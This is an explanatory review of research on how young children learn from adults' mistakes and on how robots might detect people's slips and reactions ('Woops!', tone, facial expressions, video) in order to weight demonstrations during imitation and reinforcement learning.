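Want and Harris (2001), in *Learning from other people's mistakes*, gave 68 two- and three-year-olds a tool task they could not solve unaided. After a correct demonstration, all the children managed at least part of the solution. When the adult first made a mistake and then did the task correctly, most three-year-olds solved the whole task, while two-year-olds still managed only part of it. A second study, with 100 children and a different tool task, found the same age difference.

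Horner and Whiten (2007) repeated the trap-tube comparison in *Learning From Others' Mistakes?* but did not find that seeing mistakes helped. Their experimenter said "uhh ooh!" in a disappointed voice when the toy fell into the trap and "yay!" when it came out. Thirty children aged three and four each had ten tries, with four demonstrations spread among the tries. One group of ten saw only successes, another saw a mistake before each success, and a third saw the stick move above the tube without going in.

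The children who had seen only successes got the toy out on a median of 50% of tries, and those who had also seen mistakes on 55%. Choosing an end at random would give 50%. Only one child in each group did reliably better than chance. The averages, calculated from the individual scores, were about 55% and 58%. With so few children, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 18 points in favour of seeing only successes to 25 points in favour of seeing mistakes as well, so the experiment does not rule out a substantial benefit from seeing mistakes.

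Nine children aged five and six did much better, with a median of 90% in all three groups. Children who can already solve the task have little to gain from someone else's mistakes, so this result can't show whether mistakes would help children who find it difficult.

Horner and Whiten also made the task harder. Want and Harris turned their tube around between tries, so the correct end alternated and a child could succeed by switching ends each time. Horner and Whiten kept the tube still and placed the toy on either side of the trap in a random order. Want and Harris's comparison between demonstrations is still informative, because all the children in their study used the same tube. But children who had watched the stick go in at one end and then the other may have been more likely to try switching ends, which would have helped even if they didn't understand the trap.

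A single correct push doesn't show the child which rule to follow. Either end might work, the stick might always go in at the end the adult used, or the right end might depend on where the toy is. A mistake at the other end rules out the first possibility, but the child needs to see the toy on the other side of the trap to tell the other two apart.

Four children in Horner and Whiten's two main groups always used the same end, the one that had worked in the first demonstration. Three of the four had seen only successes. Four children are far too few to show that seeing mistakes discourages rigid copying, but the idea would be worth testing with more children. Some children who had watched the stick move above the tube copied this useless movement, and a few repeated the experimenter's exclamations.

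### When the adult marks success as a mistake

In these tool studies, the child can see that the toy is trapped, so "uhh ooh!" may add very little information. In a doctoral thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, *The role of mistakes in young children's observational learning of tool use*, 鍾 (2021) separated the adult's reaction from the physical result. In one experiment with two-year-olds and a trap tube, the adult used words and facial expressions to present getting the toy out as the mistake.

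The children still preferred getting the toy out to trapping it. They also used the adult's tool method more often than children who had seen no demonstration, so they had learned the method from an action she had marked as wrong. They may have misunderstood her reaction, or understood it and wanted the toy anyway.

The thesis also compared demonstrations in which the trapped toy stayed in view with ones in which the adult removed it and started again. Neither version made the children better at copying the successful use of the tool. But when the trapped toy stayed in view, they were more inclined to get it out in their own way, such as by hand. Counting only exact copies would have missed this effect of the mistake. The thesis concludes that the adult's intention did not influence the effect, partly because marking both outcomes as intended made no difference, but finding no difference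 is weak evidence that intention had no influence.

Watching is also a limited way to learn about traps. In *Better all by myself*, 67 children aged two and a half to three and a half either tried a trap task themselves or watched a matching demonstration. Those who had tried it did better afterwards. Children may learn more from a mistake when they have chosen the action and seen it fail.

### Ignoring a mistake and learning from it

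A toddler who skips an accidental action may still have learned from it. When a toddler spins the wheel but leaves out the lever, the copying score can't show whether the child has forgotten the lever or remembers exactly what it does. "Woops!" signals that the adult was not recommending the lever. But the lever moves the same way whether she hit it deliberately or by accident, so the accident is still good evidence about how the toy works.

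Researchers could test this by giving the accident an effect of its own. Suppose spinning the wheel turns on the lights and hitting the lever rings a bell. The adult spins the wheel on purpose, then knocks the lever and says "Woops!". If the child then copies only the wheel spin, the adult brings out a sleeping teddy and asks the child to wake it with the bell. A child who goes straight to the lever must have learned from the accident while choosing not to copy it. Some children should see the toy without a demonstration, to check whether the lever's effect is easy to discover. A robot could likewise lose useful information if its training dropped every marked mistake.

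The trap-tube mistake teaches something slightly different because the adult puts the stick in on purpose. When that fails, it shows that the method she chose doesn't work. A slip of the hand isn't evidence about her method, although it can still reveal what a part of the toy does. A child who treated every "Woops!" as proof of a bad method would sometimes reject a good one that the adult had carried out clumsily.

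Mistakes can also affect whom children trust. Ronfard and Corriveau (2016) report that three-year-olds may avoid learning from a teacher who has made a single mistake. Children might therefore learn less from a demonstration that includes an error, even when the correct action follows. Saying "Woops!" might protect the teacher's credibility by showing that she noticed the error. Researchers could test this by comparing the same mistake with and without "Woops!", ideally then having the children decide whether to learn something new from her.

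## What people say when they slip, and what machines can detect

In the toddler studies, the experimenter followed a script and said "There!" or "Woops!" after each action. People who teach robots have no script and may slip without saying anything. How useful these cues are to a robot therefore depends on how often people produce them and how well software can recognise them.

### Recordings of people teaching a robot

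In *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022) analysed recordings of 18 university students teaching a robot arm two tasks: taking an object out of a box with a push-button lid, and cutting up a wooden banana held together with Velcro. Each student demonstrated each task once with their own hands and once by moving the robot's arm through the steps. The researchers asked half the students to say what they were doing as they went along, and told the others only that the robot could watch and listen.

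| How the student demonstrated | Instruction | Share of time with speech | Share of time with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With their own hands | Robot can listen | 58% | 9% |
| With their own hands | Please narrate | 90% | 5% |
| By moving the robot's arm | Robot can listen | 28% | 20% |
| By moving the robot's arm | Please narrate | 72% | 25% |

Students made far more errors when they moved the robot's arm, and those the researchers hadn't asked to narrate said little. Speech filled only 21% of the time during their errors. An "oops" takes less than a second, so it could clearly mark a long error that was otherwise silent. But the annotators heard no frustration and hardly any surprise in this group, which suggests that a robot would often get no emotional signal unless it asked people to talk.

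Some students said "oops!" or "oh oh" when something went wrong, although Saran and colleagues do not report how often. Otherwise, the students' words during errors were much like their words the rest of the time. The annotators could label speech as frustrated, surprised, encouraging or laughing, but not as satisfied, so the study can't show whether people naturally say anything like "There!" when a step goes well.

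The researchers had expected more expressive speech during errors. Among students who narrated while moving the arm, annotators heard frustration during 15% of error time and 1% of the remaining time, and surprise during 19% and 4%. Neither difference was reliable with nine students. Average pitch was almost the same (135 Hz during errors, 140 Hz otherwise), but average loudness was about a third lower during errors, a reliable difference. Sakkalou's live accidental markers were also quieter than her intended ones, but she measured single words, while these averages cover everything a student said while struggling with a gripper.

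Saran and colleagues attribute the lower values during errors to the fact that most of each demonstration was free of errors. That could explain lower peaks, since a longer stretch of speech is more likely to include a loud moment, but not a lower average. The students may have spoken more quietly while they concentrated. The pitch figures for students who were not asked to narrate are hard to use. The average during errors was 82 Hz, with a standard deviation of about 87, which makes sense only if students who said nothing were counted as zero.

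These reactions were natural, in that nobody told the students to make mistakes or how to respond to them. But the definition of an error was very broad. It included accidentally dropping an object, forgetting a step, failing to cut all the way through the banana, and deliberately repeating a step. In this report's terms, it combines accidental actions with intended actions that failed, and even with some intended actions that may have worked. A program that detected these errors perfectly would identify when the demonstration had stopped going smoothly, but not whether the person had meant to do what they just did.

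### How well a program found the errors

The researchers then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, to find errors in one-second pieces of the recordings. They used only recordings of students who had narrated. The table gives F1 scores for demonstrations in which the student moved the robot's arm. F1 combines the share of real errors that a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

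| Information the program received | Box task | Banana task |
|---|---|---|
| None (best constant answer) | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Computed pitch, loudness and timing | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Video | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Annotators' labels for the speech | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Annotators' labels and video | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Saran and colleagues conclude that the sound of speech carries rich information about errors, but the high scores depend on the annotators' labels, which a robot would not have. The annotators could see the video and gave each label along with a step or an error they had identified, so the labels may reflect what they saw as well as what they heard. With measurements a computer could make itself, the scores were only slightly better than those of a program that always gave the same answer.

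Even these scores may overstate how well the program would work in a home robot, which would have to respond to people it had never heard before. The researchers divided the one-second pieces at random between training and testing, so the program could train on one moment of a student's struggle and be tested on the next. Recognising the words would also have been hard with the tools of the time. A commercial speech recogniser got an average of 59% of the words wrong when students were moving the robot's arm.

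### Praise, prohibition and a robot dinosaur

Engineers began with an easier problem, recognising praise, prohibition, comfort and bids for attention from the sound of speech alone. *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) described a way for Kismet, an expressive mechanical head at MIT, to do this. The lecture slides *Building Robots with Presence* (Breazeal, 2002) trace the four speech patterns to Anne Fernald's work on speech to infants and illustrate them with phrases such as "No no baby" and "Can you get it?". People who talked to Kismet could check its face to see whether their praise or scolding had registered.

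Kismet's recogniser is now mainly of historical interest, but its categories contrast with "There!" and "Woops!". Speakers use praise and prohibition deliberately to tell the listener whether they approve, whereas "Woops!" usually concerns the speaker's own action and often slips out. A robot limited to Kismet's four categories might classify "Woops!" as a prohibition and treat its own behaviour as wrong.

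In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2009) had people talk freely to a robotic dinosaur while it chose toy buildings to knock down. Without being told to, the speakers used intensely emotional tones, whereas the speech that Saran's team recorded was mostly ordinary. People may have talked to the dinosaur as they would to a pet or a child. The situations also differed, since Kim's participants were responding to the robot's choices and Saran's were busy with a task of their own.

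Two of Kim's other findings make tone harder to interpret. People changed how they spoke depending on how well the robot had done so far, so a cheerful "yes!" might reflect relief after several failures as much as the quality of the latest choice. They also began speaking before the robot had finished its action, so software that always links a remark to the last completed action would sometimes pick the wrong one. These reactions were natural, but people were expressing approval or displeasure at what the robot did and had not slipped themselves.

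### When the voice contradicts the words

Since then, engineers have built audio-language models, which take in recorded speech and answer in text. These models can use both words and tone, but difficulties arise when the two disagree. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives the example of someone saying angrily, "Well done—now we're both trapped." A speech system that relied mainly on the words took this for happiness. A robot that made the same mistake would interpret an angry remark as praise just after something had gone wrong.

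*Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from such cases. A language model invented situations, such as having to wish someone you dislike a happy birthday, and a speech synthesiser produced the lines. Twelve people checked the recordings and discarded those in which the tone did not clearly convey the intended emotion, leaving 378 clips in Chinese and English, about three seconds long on average. Peng and colleagues report that leading systems did much worse when tone and words conflicted.

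The test measures how well systems recognise emotion in synthetic speech. The checks make the correct answers more trustworthy but also remove the ambiguous tones that people often use. A muttered "great" from someone who has just dropped a cup could be harder to interpret than anything in the set. Synthetic anger may also be harder or easier for systems to recognise than real anger.

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, looked instead for conflicts between words and voice in existing recordings. They rated each utterance for valence (how positive it is), arousal (how excited it is) and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems), once using a dictionary of word ratings and once from the sound. They considered a conflict more likely the further apart the two ratings were. Their conflict scores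 correlated fairly well with people's judgements (0.65).

The researchers used three collections of speech: acted emotional sentences, dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, and spontaneous monologues from online videos. OpenAI's GPT-audio made more mistakes when words and voice conflicted. It identified the right emotion 94% of the time when words and voice agreed and 85% when they did not, on a test set of acted sentences with the more detailed of two prompts. After adjusting for the emotion, the length of the utterance and other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in conflict raised the odds of an error by 25% for the acted sentences, 15% for *Friends* and 20% for the monologues.

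Jing and Laban attribute this to the difficulty of combining two channels that disagree. The acted sentences fit that explanation best. For the monologues, conflict raised the odds of an error by about as much (22%) when GPT-audio received only a transcript. The voice couldn't have caused errors in that condition, so these utterances may have been hard for some other reason. Results for the other two models were inconsistent, so the effect is well established only for GPT-audio.

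When GPT-audio heard the actors in *Friends* as well as reading their lines, its accuracy fell from 61% to 54% with the detailed prompt and from 60% to 58% with the simpler one. A model that can hear tone of voice evidently does not always use it well. However, in *Friends* and the monologues, GPT-audio made fewer mistakes about angry speech when the words conflicted with the voice, perhaps because an angry voice is so distinctive. Annoyance might therefore be easier for a robot to recognise than other reactions.

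Sakkalou's toddlers had to rely on tone because they did not know the words, and audio-language models may be poor at this. Jing and Laban cite work by Chen and colleagues in which models tended to answer "neutral" when the words were uninformative. They also cite work by Billa in which models mostly followed the words when the voice conflicted with them, even when instructed to trust the voice. Human listeners often give more weight to tone. Jing and Laban's own results are of little use for judging one-word exclamations, because they had to leave out utterances with no words in their dictionary, about a fifth of the *Friends* test lines, including short ones such as "What?".

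A fair test would be to play "Ochi" and "Nato" to current models, swapping which word goes with which tone, and ask them which action the speaker meant to do. The emotion tests don't measure this, because a model could recognise every satisfied and dissatisfied voice correctly and still behave as the valence account predicts.

### Videos of things going wrong

A robot might also be able to see a slip. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, collected 20,338 clips, over 50 hours of video, from "fail" compilations on YouTube. The amateur footage showed people falling off rafts, walking into gates and losing games. The researchers kept clips 3 to 30 seconds long and paid online workers to mark when failure began, which they also described as when the actions started to become unintentional. Three workers marked each clip, and their answers typically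 differed by about half a second.

The researchers then tested whether a neural network could find the same moment from the images. A fourth worker's answers provided the human comparison.

| Who or what marked the moment | Within 1 second | Within a quarter of a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth worker | 88% | 62% |
| Network first trained on labelled videos of actions | 76% | 47% |
| Network first trained to judge a video's playback speed | 65% | 37% |
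| Always choosing the middle of the clip | 53% | 21% |
| Chance | 26% | 7% |

Always choosing the middle of the clip was right more than half the time at the looser standard, because clips in compilations tend to build up to the mishap. The networks clearly did better, so they had picked up something about the events. Training on playback speed is clever because speed is a cue to intention. People seem to sit down on purpose when they lower themselves into a chair, and to fall when they drop into it suddenly.

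In another test, the network classified one-second pieces as intentional, unintentional or in transition between the two. The best version was right 64% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and it labeled 28% of the intentional pieces unintentional. At that rate, a robot that learned only from actions labeled intentional would discard much useful demonstration. The researchers also sorted 270 clips by the cause of the mishap. The networks performed worst on slips on ice and sudden intrusions, such as a bird swooping in.

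The test's labels record failure more directly than intention, despite its name. In one of the researchers' examples, two children play a competitive game that one of them has to lose, and the loser may have meant every move. Everything after the marked moment also counts as unintentional, even if a person who slips then deliberately grabs a railing. Lucky accidents are missing because people don't put them in fail compilations and the researchers removed clips in which most workers saw no failure. The mishaps are mostly natural, though some people stage such videos, and the selection favours spectacular mishaps over small ones, such as a hand brushing a lever.

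Among later datasets, *Learning Goals from Failure* (2020) added written descriptions of what people were trying to do and how they failed, and *Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) labelled both the goal-directed and the unintentional action in each clip. With these additions, researchers can ask a model whether someone who fell off a skateboard had been trying to jump a step, which is much closer to what a learner needs to know than the time of the fall.

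The 2019 scores don't show what models can do now. Those networks saw about a second of video at a time, while current vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, can take in the whole clip and draw on general knowledge about skateboards and ice. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) tested models on displays in which moving dots represent a person's body. Models were better at inferring the intention behind an action when they were also better at naming it. They may infer the purpose from the type of action, as a person might infer thirst from seeing someone drink. That would not help with the box, where the adult's hand moves in much the same way whether or not she means to push the lever.

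### Reactions to a robot's mistakes

Robots also make mistakes, and the people around them may show that they have noticed. A series of competitions called ERR@HRI tests whether software can detect these mistakes from people's reactions. The first, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge (2024)*, used recordings of 23 people talking to a robot that coached them in well-being. Teams had to detect three different things, any of which a frown could indicate: the robot's mistakes, the user's awkwardness and breakdowns in the conversation.

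In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, which describes the second competition, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) made a related distinction between a machine's errors and users' attempts to correct it. They used about 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Coders marked 414 occasions when the machine departed from its design, for example by interrupting or failing to answer. They separately marked 224 occasions when the user tried to correct the machine, usually by interrupting. The second set of labels is closer to a measure of dissatisfaction than of failure, because users sometimes object to a machine that is working as designed and let some real errors pass without any visible reaction.

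The organisers provided a simple program for teams to beat, which used facial movements, head position, voice and words. Its results imply that it detected about 34 of 86 design errors and raised 163 false alarms over 20 conversations, about eight per conversation. For users' corrections, it detected 9 of 31 and raised 97 false alarms. Its accuracy on that task was 97% when scored on short stretches of the recordings. But only about 3% of the stretches used for training contained a correction, so a program that never raised an alarm would probably have scored about the same. Two teams did better than the organisers' program.

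In 2026 the organisers moved from conversations to webcam videos of people's faces. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 45 people who watched 46 short videos, 40 of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. Software had to decide from a viewer's face alone whether the video showed a failure. The organisers' program averaged an F1 score of 0.50 across the two answers, whereas always answering "failure" would have averaged about 0.46. Three teams entered and beat the organisers' programs, although the paper does not give the margins.

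These reactions were spontaneous, but the viewers had nothing at stake, and some may have watched a robot drop something without changing their expression. Their faces would still be labeled "failure", because the labels describe the videos, and this may account for some of the low score. The videos showed failures by both people and robots, so a robot could not determine from a correct answer whose mistake the viewer had seen or whether the action was intentional.

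For the competition's other task, 29 people watched scenes that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether they would end well or badly. Software had to infer each prediction from about two seconds of the viewer's face. Given one viewer who expected a bad ending and one who expected a good ending, the organisers' program would tell which was which about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A robot could react to a worried face in time to stop, whereas an "oops" comes too late. But the labels record what viewers expected, so detecting a worried viewer counted as correct even if the scene went on to end well.

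## Robots that learn from a teacher's markers, and their errors

Software that detects an "oops" or tracks a person's facial expressions will often be wrong about whether the person acted by accident. A robot can still use it by treating each marker as evidence and copying an action more strongly the more likely it is that the person intended it.

### Weighting the copied actions

The simplest way to do this is to estimate, for every action in a recording, the probability *w* that the person intended it. Training then searches for the policy that minimises

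Σ −*w* log π(*a* | *s*)

The sum Σ runs over all the recorded moments, and *s* and *a* are again the situation and what the person did. Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy would do *a* in situation *s*. The term −log π(*a* | *s*), with the natural logarithm, measures how far the policy is from copying the person. It is 0 when the policy is certain to do what the person did, 0.7 when it would do so half the time, and 4.6 when it would do so once in a hundred times. Multiplying by *w* means that failing to copy a doubtful action adds little to the sum.

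Suppose a robot has ten recordings of someone reaching for the box with the wheel and the lever. In nine of them she spins the wheel, and in one her hand catches the lever. The policy that minimises the sum chooses each action in proportion to the total weight of the recordings that show it. With equal weights, it hits the lever 10% of the time. If each spin has a weight of 0.95 and the lever recording has a weight of 0.1, it hits the lever about 1% of the time.

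The rule helps much less when a robot has seen only one demonstration. If hitting the lever is the only action recorded for that situation, the robot will learn the same policy with any weight above zero. Real policies also generalise from similar situations, which reduces the problem. But with very few demonstrations, lowering the weight of a suspected accident may achieve little unless it is set to zero.

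A weight of zero removes the accident from training, so the policy learns nothing from it. Penalising the accident trains the policy to avoid it. A negative weight does this, but the sum then falls without limit as the probability of the action approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the sum through that one term. Using −log(1 − π(*a* | *s*)) for accidents avoids this problem, because the term reaches its minimum of 0 when the policy never does the action.

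If someone hits a lever by accident, that is a reason for a robot to give the action zero weight. Penalizing the action would require further evidence that it did harm. A robot should learn to avoid spilling milk, but if it learns to avoid a lever that someone once bumped, it may be unable to do another task that needs the lever.

### When accidents are rare

How much a robot should trust a marker depends on how often people act by accident. The table shows the results for 1,000 actions with a hypothetical detector that flags 80% of accidents and wrongly flags 10% of intended actions.

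| | Half are accidents | 5% are accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Intended actions flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Probability that a flagged action was intended | 50/450 = 0.11 | 95/135 = 0.70 |
| Share of accidents after discarding every flagged action | 18% | 1% |
| Share of accidents after weighting by *w* | 25% | 4% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the toddler experiments, where about half the actions were accidents, nearly every flagged action would be an accident. When only 5% of actions are accidents, most flagged actions are intended. The same is true whenever accidents make up less than about 11% of actions.

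Discarding flagged actions can still be worthwhile. In the second column, it loses 95 of 950 good actions but cuts the share of accidents from 5% to about 1%. A robot with thousands of recordings could spare those good actions, but one with two recordings probably could not. Weighting by *w* keeps all the good actions but only reduces the share of accidents from 5% to 4%, because a flagged action still counts for 0.70. The detector's accuracy alone can't determine which method is better, because that also depends on how much harm a copied slip would do compared with the loss of a good example.

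False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across a task. The students Saran and colleagues recorded spoke more quietly during errors, perhaps because they were concentrating. If so, a detector that treated quiet speech as a sign of error would also flag fiddly steps that went well, and the robot would lose examples of the steps that are hardest to learn.

### Adding up repeated reactions

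A person who watches a robot practise may react to the same action several times, and the robot can combine these reactions. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, gave a formula for doing so. Each comment is "right" or "wrong", and each is correct with probability *C*. If an action has received Δ more "rights" than "wrongs", the probability that it is a good action is

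*C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ)

With *C* = 0.8, one extra "right" gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. With *C* = 0.55, three extra "rights" give only 0.65.

Griffith and colleagues combined a version of this rule that allows one good action per situation with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward, such as points in a game. They tested their method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. When the teacher commented on every action and was always right, the method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher. The best of three methods that turned the comments into numerical rewards scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher commented on half the actions and 80% of the comments were correct, Griffith's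 method did better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

The simulated teacher made its mistakes at random, as the formula requires. People's misleading reactions are more likely to repeat. If someone laughs every time the robot's arm jerks, and the software counts laughter as praise, three laughs are enough to raise the estimated probability that jerking is the right action to 98%.

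### Experiments with voices and faces

In an early experiment with real speech, *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, Kim and Scassellati had a humanoid robot called Nico improve its wave. Knierim, Jain and colleagues report in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) that the system took speech in 25-millisecond snippets, measured three energy-related features, and searched for the wave that best satisfied a human tutor. Waving is an unusually good task for this method because a wave that pleases the tutor is, by definition, a success.

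Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used facial expressions and head movements as feedback. Seventeen people watched a game in which a taxi drove around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, which gave them a reason to care, but the researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Their reactions were therefore implicit feedback, which a learner treats as information about its behaviour although nobody meant it as a rating.

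Six of the researchers first tried to rank the three kinds of event in the game from best to worst using only each viewer's facial reactions, with the game's objects disguised. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and guessing averages 0, their average scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57. Only one of the six did reliably better than guessing, which suggests that the reactions were not an easy signal for the software to use.

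A neural network trained on the recordings nevertheless did better than guessing on new episodes from the same viewers. Cui and colleagues then ran a live test with ten new people, in which the taxi revised its estimate of what each event was worth as it drove. It scored better than a taxi driving at random in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the values it favoured at the end would lead to the best possible driving. But random driving is easy to beat, and running the same program on shuffled reactions would have better shown how much the faces contributed. The network also transferred to another task, using reactions from 14 of the original viewers to rank eight recordings of a robot arm sorting rubbish in roughly the right order (rank correlation 0.70).

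Knierim and colleagues asked whether tone adds anything to the words "yes" and "no". They tested 28 people in 14 pairs. One person in each pair, the teacher, watched a simulated robot that had to carry a nut to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The teacher could say only "yes" and "no", and was told to speak as if to a two-year-old. The other person steered the robot by listening to the teacher, and could not see the nut, the squirrel or the bombs. The teachers believed they were talking to a program.

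Nearly all the teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes", but loudness was reliably related to the quality of a move for only three of the 14, and for one of those three the relationship was reversed. Across the whole group, there was no reliable relationship. The positive results may also be partly due to the words themselves, because the researchers counted the loudness of a "yes" as positive and that of a "no" as negative. Even so, adding tone to an existing learning program improved its choices for three of the four teachers whose recordings were complete enough to use.

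The second study by Knierim and colleagues is closer to the scene with the box, because the person commented on their own actions. One player demonstrated three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". The researchers trained a program on the demonstrations with and without the player's voice.

| Game | Average score without the voice | Average score with the voice |
|---|---|---|
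| Ms. Pac-Man | 414 | 663 |
| Seaquest | 679 | 704 |
| Space Invaders | 1,235 | 1,781 |

The gains in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders are large (60% and 44%), but each figure is the best of three training runs, and all the runs depend on one player. The player's voice supplied both words and tone, so we can't tell from the scores how much the tone contributed. The player mostly said "no" after losing points or a life. The program therefore learned which results were bad, without having to distinguish slips from poor plans carried out as intended.

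### The wrong action

A robot that attaches "Woops!" to the wheel instead of the lever discards the intended action and keeps the accidental one. This can easily happen. Kim and colleagues recorded people talking to a robotic dinosaur and divided what teachers say into direction before an action, guidance while the learner is showing what it is about to do, and feedback once the action is complete. Only feedback is a judgment of what the learner has just done. The Atari player's remarks also included reactions to recent events and guidance about what was coming.

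Facial reactions have the same problem, since they can come late or in anticipation. The program that analyzed the faces of the taxi's viewers waited after each event so that it could use video from both before and after it. The arm's movements were too long for that stretch of video to cover, so the researchers had to average the reactions over each whole recording. The averages were enough to rank the recordings, but not to identify a single bad movement.

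A robot could instead spread a marker's effect over several nearby actions. For example, if a marker signals an accident 90% of the time, and has a 60% chance of referring to the action just completed, 30% to the one before and 10% to the next one, then the chances that these actions were intended are 46%, 73% and 91%. If the robot weights each action by its chance and the accident was the action just completed, the good actions on either side keep most of their influence, but the accident keeps almost half of its own.

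### Unhappiness with the result

A person who sighs after twisting a stuck lid still meant to twist it. If the robot treats the sigh as a sign of an accident and gives the twist zero weight, it loses the one step that shows how the jar should open. But copying the twist exactly would not help, because it failed. The robot needs to keep the goal and look for a better way to reach it, as the 18-month-olds seemed to do when they completed an action after watching an adult's frustrated attempts.

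The opposite mistake is to copy a lucky accident. A person who bumps the light switch and says "Oh, nice!" has shown the robot something useful about the switch, but not how people normally turn on the light. The robot would need at least two estimates, one for whether the person meant the action and another for whether the result was welcome, because a single weight for each action can't represent both.

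The experiments with the taxi, the squirrel and the Atari games can't show whether a program would tell these cases apart, because their scores all depended on whether things had gone well. A fair test would include deliberate actions that fail and accidents that turn out well, and would score the two estimates separately.

### One slip in a good demonstration

Discarding every demonstration that contains a marked mistake would be simpler than dropping single actions, but much more wasteful. Suppose the detector that wrongly flags 10% of intended actions is applied to a demonstration of 20 actions, none of them accidental. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that no action is flagged is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The robot would therefore reject about seven of every eight such demonstrations, even though they contain no mistakes.

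If 5% of actions were accidents, the detector would accept only about one demonstration in 18. Most of the rejected demonstrations would contain a long run of good actions and at most one or two accidents.

Discarding the whole demonstration also removes whatever the person did after the slip. They may have pushed a knocked lever back and carried on, or picked up a dropped can and tried again. A robot will also make slips, and it can learn from these corrections how to recover. Weighting each action separately keeps the corrections, provided the software does not label them as part of the accident.

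### Laughter, politeness and sarcasm

Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Laughter is just as hard to use as evidence of intention, because a person may laugh after knocking the lever by mistake or after putting their boots on their hands as a joke. A program that treats both laughs as pleasure will give more weight to the slip, while one that treats laughter as a sign of a mistake will discard the joke, which the person meant. The person's next action may be more informative, since someone who laughs and then puts the lever back probably didn't mean to move it.

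People may also sound more approving than they are. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) used a simulated robot to examine the common assumption that a person's rewards work like ordinary rewards in reinforcement learning. According to *Sophie's Kitchen*, an MIT Media Lab page about this line of research, people gave more positive than negative feedback overall. The teachers in the squirrel game did too. People may do this out of politeness, to encourage the learner, or because the learner is doing well. If the reason is politeness, a flat "yes" from someone who usually sounds delighted could be a mild complaint. A robot would miss it unless it compared each reaction with that person's usual ones.

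Sarcasm is rarer but can do more damage, because it is hard for software to recognise and tends to come just after something has gone wrong. A program could be right about 95% of all remarks and still be wrong about many of those that follow an accident. Testing it on everyday speech would hide the problem, because few of the remarks would be sarcastic.

### Silence

When a teacher gives no feedback, the meaning depends on how they usually teach. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied people who trained a virtual dog to chase rats away by rewarding it, punishing it or doing neither. The paper calls trainers balanced if they usually responded to both correct and incorrect actions, reward-focused if they usually responded only to correct ones, and punishment-focused if they usually responded only to incorrect ones.

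Suppose a dog trainer misjudges 10% of the dog's actions, and half of the actions are correct. A reward-focused trainer who rewards 90% of the actions that look correct and punishes 10% of those that look incorrect will stay silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones. An action met with silence then has an 18% chance of being correct. If the trainer is punishment-focused, with the two rates reversed, the chance is 82%. A program that assumes the wrong style will therefore misinterpret most silences.

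Loftin and colleagues designed one of their programs to work out the trainer's style. Once explicit rewards and punishments have made the correct action clear in some situations, the program can check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after right actions or after wrong ones in those situations. They report that programs that took account of the trainer's style needed less feedback than programs that treated feedback as a numerical reward.

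Silence during a demonstration is different, because the person is acting instead of judging. Suppose 5% of actions are accidents, and people say "oops" after 30% of accidents and 1% of intended actions. If the person says nothing, the chance that the action was an accident falls only from 5% to 3.6%. The students who taught the robot arm were often silent during their errors, so a robot shouldn't treat silence as approval.

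### Differences between people and languages

In the first two studies by Loftin and colleagues, trainers were reward-focused in 55% of sessions and balanced in 41%. Some of these volunteers came from online groups for dog trainers, and many of those had probably learned to rely on rewards. In later studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 86% of sessions were balanced and only 11% were reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made little difference, with between 83% and 88% of sessions balanced. A program set up for one group of trainers would often have misinterpreted what the other group meant by giving no feedback.

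Some differences are between individual teachers. The teacher in the squirrel game who was louder after worse moves would have misled any program that assumed louder praise means a better move. In the formula by Griffith and colleagues, such a teacher has a *C* below 0.5, so the formula correctly counts each "right" as evidence against the action. But the robot can learn that *C* is low only by checking the teacher's reactions to actions already known to be good or bad.

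Knierim and colleagues reduced some of these differences by measuring each teacher's voice against that person's own average. This corrects for people who are always loud but not for people who use loudness differently. A short opening session could help, with the person reacting to actions already labeled for the robot as right or wrong. The benefit might not last, because the MIT researchers found that people change how they give rewards as they come to understand the learner.

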